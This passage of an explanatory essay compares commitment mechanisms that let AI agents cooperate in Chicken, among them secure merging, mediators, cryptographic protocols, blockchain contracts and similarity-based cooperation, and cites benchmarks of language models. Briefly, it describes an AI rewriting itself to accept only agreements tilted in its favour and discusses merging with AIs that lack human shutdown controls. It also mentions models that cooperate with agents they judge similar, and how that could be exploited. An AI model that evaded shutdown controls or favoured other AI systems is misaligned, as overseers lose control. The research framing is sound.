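4. Both agents shut down.

An agent could cheat at step 3 by keeping its resources after the other has given theirs up. Dai's remedy is to write fallback instructions into the joint machine. If only one agent transfers its resources, the machine uses them exactly as that agent would have. It carries out the agreement only if both transfer, so neither agent risks anything by transferring.

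In Chicken, these instructions protect A but may not give B a reason to take part. If A would have Swerved on learning that B was committed to going Straight, the machine Swerves as well, and B gets 4 by keeping its car, compared with 3 for merging. The agents can prevent this by having the machine go Straight if it receives only one car. B then gets at most 1 by keeping its car, but A may get 0 instead of 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A doesn't have to choose between protecting itself and punishing B, because defecting does both.

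To merge securely, each agent has to confirm that the other has permanently given up control, including control over anyone who still takes its orders. One participant compared this to two callers who agree to hang up on the count of three. Transferring resources gradually doesn't help, because a procedure that risks nothing at any stage would also be safe for a single transfer, and any other procedure still puts something at risk. Dai admitted that he was assuming the necessary technology. He later noted that AIs that humans can shut down or modify probably couldn't merge with AIs that lack the same controls.

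Another participant asked what merging adds, since two agents who exchange messages already form one system spread over two machines. Dai answered with the example of two people who program a robot together, give it all their property and die. Either person can go back on the deal while they are both alive, but after their deaths only the robot can act.

### Two formal games

Dai conjectured that merging and code disclosure make the same agreements possible. Agents who know each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and several machines running one procedure amount to a single machine in several places. A participant in the discussion tested the conjecture by defining two games that players can build on top of any ordinary game:

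- In the merging game, each player names a joint plan, which sets a strategy for both players, and a fallback strategy for itself. If both name the same plan, they play it. Otherwise, each plays its fallback.
- The swapping game is the program game under another name.

In Chicken, three choices in the merging game correspond to familiar programs.

| Program | Joint plan | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
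| YieldBot | Both Swerve | Swerve |
| FairBot | Both Swerve | Straight |
| StraightBot | I go Straight, you Swerve | Straight |

These choices give the same payoffs against one another as the programs do. For example, the first choice gets 1 against the third, because their plans differ and their fallbacks are Swerve and Straight. The contest between the three programs therefore continues under merging, through the players' choice of plan and fallback.

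Every equilibrium of the merging game has a counterpart in the swapping game. In the counterpart, both players submit the text-matching program from the folk theorem, with the joint plan as its target and the fallbacks as its punishments. The participant who defined the games thought the converse was also true but couldn't prove it. The participant's idea was that a swapping-game equilibrium with no counterpart in the merging game would need programs that act differently depending on what the other program does. In general, those programs would have to solve the halting problem by determining whether any given program will ever finish, which no program can do.

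Slepnev found a shorter argument. As in the folk theorem, each player gets at least its security value in any equilibrium of the swapping game. In the merging game, both players can make the same outcome their plan, and each can choose a fallback that limits the other to its security value, so neither can gain by naming a different plan.

This argument assumes that a fallback can hold a player down to their security value, which is what they can guarantee when moving first. But a player who abandons the plan can choose the best reply to the other's fallback, which is like moving second. In rock-paper-scissors without randomising, the player who moves second always wins. By the minimax theorem, a player can guarantee the same amount moving first or second if players can randomise. In Chicken, that amount is 1 in both cases, even without randomising.

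### Choosing a random outcome together

The two games still differed in that players in the swapping game can toss a fair coin together without trusting each other. Suppose both submit the same program, and each includes a secretly chosen 0 or 1. The programs ignore these numbers when comparing texts, then add the two numbers together. If the sum is even, the row player goes Straight and the column player Swerves. If it is odd, they do the reverse.

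If the row player picks its number at random, the sum is equally likely to be even or odd, whatever the column player picks. The same is true if the column player picks at random, so neither can bias the result, and each gets 2.5 on average. To choose among n equally likely outcomes, the players can each pick a number from 0 to n − 1 and use the remainder when the sum is divided by n.

The original merging game had no equivalent, because a joint plan could only have the players randomise independently. The participants fixed this by letting a plan be a lottery over outcomes. Slepnev then proved that both games support exactly the lotteries that give each player at least its security value on average. Merging achieves this more simply, since the joint machine can run the lottery itself.

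Using the sum of the players' numbers to decide who goes Straight fails if one player reveals its number first. If the row player reveals a 1, the column player can pick 0 to make the sum odd, so that it goes Straight and gets 4. The column player can make the sum odd whatever number it sees. To prevent this, each player can send a hash of its number combined with some long random text, and reveal the number and text only after receiving the other's hash. Neither player can then change its number or work out the other's in advance.

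Whoever reveals last still learns the result early and may refuse to finish. Suppose the column player reveals last and sees that it will have to Swerve and get 1. If the programs respond to a refusal by randomising as in ordinary Chicken, refusing gets it 2 on average. If they respond by going Straight, refusing gets it at most 1, so it has no reason to refuse.

### A machine that serves two owners

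The joint machine also needs a decision rule, and a natural one is to maximise a weighted sum of the owners' payoffs. If the row player's weight is w and the column player's is 1 − w, the outcomes in Chicken have the following values.

| Outcome | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| Both Swerve | 3 |
| Row goes Straight, column Swerves | 1 + 3w |
| Row Swerves, column goes Straight | 4 − 3w |
| Both go Straight | 0 |

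Mutual Swerving has the highest value for any w between one third and two thirds. The owners therefore don't have to agree on exact weights, as long as neither owner's weight is more than twice the other's.

If each player got only 2 when both Swerve, no weights would make that the best outcome, because one of the outcomes where only one player Swerves always has a weighted payoff of at least 2.5. The machine would send the row player's car Straight if w were above one half, and the column player's if it were below. At exactly one half, these two outcomes tie, so the weights don't determine who goes Straight.

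One proposal is for the owners to bargain over a lottery between weights. The machine then draws one weight and keeps it. If it draws 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, each owner gets 2.5 on average. Dividing a dollar raises the same problem, since any weight above one half gives the whole dollar to one side.

Weights also have no definite meaning until the owners fix the scales of their payoffs. Rewriting the row player's payoffs as 40, 30, 10 and 0 doesn't change its preferences. But with equal weights, the machine would then have the row player go Straight while the column player Swerves, because 40 + 1 is more than the 30 + 3 from both Swerving. Each owner therefore has a reason to state its payoffs in large numbers.

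Fixed weights may not suit owners who disagree about facts. Critch has argued that such agents would bet their future influence on their predictions. Suppose the row player is 90% sure that it will rain and the column player is 90% sure that it won't. Equal weights would give each of them 50%. If the machine instead gives 80% of the weight to whoever turns out to be right and 20% to the other, each expects 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. Both prefer this deal, although one of them will end up with only 20%.

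### Who sets the weights

Dai conceded that merging enforces an agreement but doesn't help the agents reach one. He said he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining. A critic objected that there is nothing to enforce until the bargaining is over, but Dai treated bargaining and enforcement as separate problems and assumed that the agents could somehow agree on terms.

Enforcement is valuable even when the terms are easy to find. Suppose everybody knows that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9 in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. Without enforcement, A would start the war anyway if it lost the roll, and B's chance of being conquered would rise to 0.99.

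In Chicken, however, the players can race over weights instead of code. Suppose the row player proves that it will merge only if w is at least 0.7 and will otherwise go Straight. The column player gets 1 whether it accepts the merger or refuses and Swerves. If each player demands a weight of 0.7 for itself and goes Straight when refused, they never build the machine and they crash. Dai described this scenario in 2009, in which an AI rewrites itself to accept only an agreement tilted in its favor.

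The race has lower stakes when a good compromise exists. If each player demands a weight of 0.6, their demands conflict, but the machine would make both cars Swerve under either demand. The players lose nothing by bargaining over the outcome instead of the weights. If both Swerving paid only 2 each, a weight slightly above one half would be worth as much as complete control, so even a small advantage would be worth racing for. A lottery reduces this incentive, because raising a player's chance of going Straight by 10 percentage points is worth only 0.3 to that player.

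The terms of a merger also depend on who would give way without one. A column player that expects an average payoff of 2 from ordinary Chicken won't agree to a merger that gives it 1. To get a weight of 0.7, the row player must first make the column player's alternative worse by committing to go Straight, so the contest over weights depends on the earlier race to commit.

### Mediators who give advice

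A mediator can help drivers who keep control of their own cars. In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a private signal and no player gains by ignoring it. In Chicken, a mediator could pick one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability and tell each driver only its own move.

A driver told to go Straight knows that the other is Swerving, so it gets 4 by obeying and 3 by disobeying. A driver told to Swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to Swerve or go Straight. It averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 by Swerving and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 by going Straight, so it has no reason to disobey. Each driver averages (3 + 4 + 1)/3, or about 2.67.

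Advice alone can't give both drivers more than this. If the mediator recommended mutual Swerving more often, a driver told to Swerve would think it more likely that the other was Swerving too, and would go Straight. The mediator must keep each driver's advice secret from the other for the same reason, since a driver who knew that both had been told to Swerve would go Straight.

The drivers also have to trust the mediator not to take bribes. A driver could gain 4/3 on average by bribing the mediator to choose the outcome in which that driver goes Straight and the other Swerves. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in a similar traffic game, where a bribe raises a driver's average from about 4.3 to 7. No one can detect the bribe from the outcome of one game, because an honest mediator would sometimes choose the same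 outcome.

### Replacing the mediator with cryptography

Two drivers can produce the same private advice without a mediator. The cryptographers Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin published a protocol for this in 2000. In Chicken, it works roughly as follows:

1. Alice writes down the three pairs of moves, shuffles them, encrypts each move separately and sends the list to Bob.
2. Bob picks a pair at random. He disguises Alice's encrypted move so that she can't tell which pair it came from. He adds a secret number to his own encrypted move, which this kind of encryption allows without decrypting it. He then sends both back.
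3. Alice decrypts both. She learns her own move, but Bob's is hidden by his secret number. She sends him the result.
4. Bob subtracts his secret number and learns his move.

Alice shuffles the list and Bob chooses from it, so neither controls the outcome. Alice could still cheat by encrypting a list in which she always goes Straight, so each player has to give zero-knowledge proofs that it followed the rules. The protocol may also depend on parameters generated beforehand, in which case the players have to trust the person or process that generated them.

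Alice learns her move first and might quit if it is Swerve. The players can agree in advance that if she quits, Bob will go Straight and Alice will Swerve. Alice then gets 1 by quitting but averages 2 by continuing. Bob's threat is credible without a commitment because that outcome is an equilibrium of ordinary Chicken. The protocol therefore needs neither code disclosure nor binding promises. Each driver averages only one third less than if both Swerved.

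### Contracts on a blockchain

A smart contract is a program that a network of computers runs and records on a blockchain, so that no single party can easily change it. If two such contracts controlled the cars, each could require its driver to Swerve as long as the other contract was identical, and both drivers would then get 3.

The weak point is the order in which the network records the contracts. A block producer, which assembles the next batch of records, can see pending commitments before they take effect. As Sun and colleagues explain, it can simulate the results and insert its own commitment just before or after someone else's. Traders on blockchains already lose money to this practice.

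In Chicken, suppose each driver submits a contract that goes Straight unless the other driver has already committed to going Straight. The driver whose contract the block producer records first gets 4, and the other gets 1. Being first is therefore worth 3, and the drivers may bid against each other up to that amount. If they do, the winner is left with little more than 1 and the block producer keeps the rest.

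The contracts that lead both cars to Swerve work in either order, but a driver might try to prevent the other's contract from being recorded. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to be the "Stackelberg player", the one who moves first and takes most of the gain. They mention that an agent could flood the network so that nobody receives the other agents' commitments. They also cite learning experiments in which one agent proposed contracts that gave it nearly all the benefit of cooperation.

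The network must also verify that the cars obey. Cryptographic proofs could show that a neural network ran as promised, but Sun and colleagues estimate that this would take 10 to 20 times the normal running time for a model the size of GPT-2. Most real systems instead watch for cheating and penalise it afterwards. This fails when the gain from a single violation exceeds the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite an incident in which this led to a loss of $20 million.

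Reading each other's code doesn't solve every problem with shared signals either. Two cars could check that their programs are identical and then follow the same traffic signal, but an owner would gain by altering their car's sensors to misread "caution" as "fast", which leaves the program unchanged.

### Delegation, payments and repetition

A mediator can do more if the players let it act for them. In Chicken, it could publicly commit to Swerve with both cars if both drivers delegate, and to go Straight if only one does. A driver who refuses while the other delegates gets at most 1, so both delegate and get 3. This resembles secure merging, except that the players rely on an outsider instead of a machine they built together.

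Payments can change the game. Suppose both drivers sign a contract under which, if one goes Straight and the other Swerves, the first must pay the second 1.5. Going Straight against a driver who Swerves now yields 2.5, compared with 3 for Swerving. Swerving against a driver who goes Straight also yields 2.5, compared with 0 for a crash. Swerving is now better whatever the other driver does, so the equilibria in which only one driver Swerves disappear.

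That is a stronger result than code disclosure gives, but it requires a reliable enforcer and payoffs that players can transfer. Both drivers also have to sign, and one who expects to get 4 in ordinary Chicken will refuse.

Repeated play can sustain cooperation without outside enforcement. Suppose that after each round there is a probability d of another round, and both drivers Swerve until one goes Straight. From then on, the offender Swerves and the other driver goes Straight. The offender gains 1 in the round of the offense but loses 2 in every later round, so neither driver benefits from going Straight first if d is at least one third. The punishing driver gets 4 per round, which makes the threat easier to believe than a threat to crash.

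Repeated Chicken still has one-sided equilibria, in which one driver goes Straight in every round. A driver may therefore go Straight in the early rounds, hoping the other will learn to give way, but if both try this, they crash repeatedly.

### Cooperation between similar agents

An agent may not need another agent's full code to cooperate if it knows how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which designers submit policies, and each policy receives only a number measuring how different the two policies are. For example, a policy might cooperate when the number is at or below a threshold and defect otherwise.

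Suppose the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both designers set a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate. If one designer lowers their threshold to 0.9, the gap is 0.1, so their policy cooperates 80% of the time and the other's 90%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this change lowers that designer's average payoff from 3 to 2.9.

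The same policies work in Chicken under the standard payoffs, but only by a small margin. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 gives an average payoff of 2.96, which is too low to make the change worthwhile. If going Straight against a driver who Swerves had a payoff of 5 instead of 4, the same change would give an average of 3.14 and be worthwhile.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, this single number can support the same cooperative outcomes as full code disclosure. The one-sided outcomes in Chicken also remain possible. In some games, if the measure meets certain conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff.

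That result covers only symmetric games in which each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other player does. The Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, because cooperating always gives the other player 3 and defecting always gives oneself 1. Chicken is not, because a player who goes Straight instead of Swerving gains 1 if the other Swerves and loses 1 if the other goes Straight. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an unequal result in Chicken.

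They also trained neural networks on a complex version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the networks only learned to respond to each other, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the networks first practised cooperating with copies and defecting against random opponents, and 26 of those runs ended in partial cooperation.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on five games, including Chicken. They gave each model a score from 0% to 100% for how similar it was to its opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but stopped cooperating at higher scores. In Chicken, the score affected behaviour mainly when it was low.

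One way to explain such choices is to model an agent who expects the other to copy any change of strategy with probability b. If b is 0, this is ordinary equilibrium reasoning. If b is 1, the agents behave as exact copies and choose the best strategy that both can use, which in Chicken is to Swerve. With the standard payoffs, mutual Swerving is stable when b is at least one half, because a driver who goes Straight with a small probability gains 1 each time it does so but loses 2 each time the other does.

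The experiments give little reason to rely on similarity scores yet. The choice of test for calculating the score made almost no difference, and Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores that were random noise. Models that judged similarity for themselves consistently rated other models as very similar. In Chicken, a designer might be able to exploit this by convincing the other model that the two are alike, then going Straight for a payoff of 4.

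### Comparing the mechanisms

The table compares the mechanisms in a single game of Chicken, except for repetition.

| Mechanism | What the players must trust | Can both get 3? | Who fixes the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure merging | The joint construction and the transfer of resources | Yes | Whoever first fixes the terms it will accept |
| Mediator's advice | The mediator's honesty and secrecy | No, at most 8/3 each | The mediator, who can advise both at once |
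| Cryptographic advice | The encryption, the proofs and any prior setup | No, at most 8/3 each | The protocol, which lets one player learn its move first |
| Delegation to a mediator | The mediator's promise to follow its rule | Yes | Whoever chooses the rule |
| Payment contract | The enforcer | Yes, if both sign | Whoever can insist on its own terms |
| Blockchain contract | The network and its link to the cars | Yes | The block producer |
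| Repetition | The chance of further rounds | Yes, if that chance is at least 1/3 | Nobody, though early rounds can set a pattern |
| Similarity | The similarity score | Yes, if it tracks behaviour closely enough | Nobody, if the designers choose at the same time |

The only large comparison of such mechanisms tested language models on games other than Chicken. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2024 and 2025 play the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. They told each model to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. A score of 0 is the payoff when everybody defects, and a score of 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

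| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's own recent games | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing earlier partners' games | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Delegation to a mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Payment contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The differences are striking because Tewolde and colleagues prove much the same guarantee for all four families of mechanism. Each family can sustain any outcome that is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game. Reputation needs the fuller history for this, and both reputation and repetition need a high enough chance of further rounds. Mutual Swerving in Chicken qualifies because it is better for both drivers than the equilibrium in which they randomise. But the guarantee doesn't remove bad equilibria, so the models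 still had to reach the good one.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators may work better because they make the new incentives easier to understand. A reputation system requires a model to interpret a history, and the version with more information did worse. The ranking also depends on the details of each design. The models proposed and voted on the terms of contracts and mediators, but the reputation systems gave them no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour.

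The average for contracts doesn't show how unequal the scores were. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557. The contracts enforced cooperation but let some models get better terms. Conflict over terms would probably matter more in Chicken, which the benchmark doesn't include.

Glass suggests adding published strategies to the benchmark as another mechanism. In his dictator game, the judging model resembles a mediator with no plan of its own, since it only carries out the conditions the players wrote. Comparing published strategies with mediation could show how much of a mediator's success comes from its commitment and how much from players understanding one another. Glass also suspects that models defect in one-shot games partly because they can't read their opponents' strategies. His tournament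 can't confirm this, because the model applied strategies it was given rather than choosing its own.
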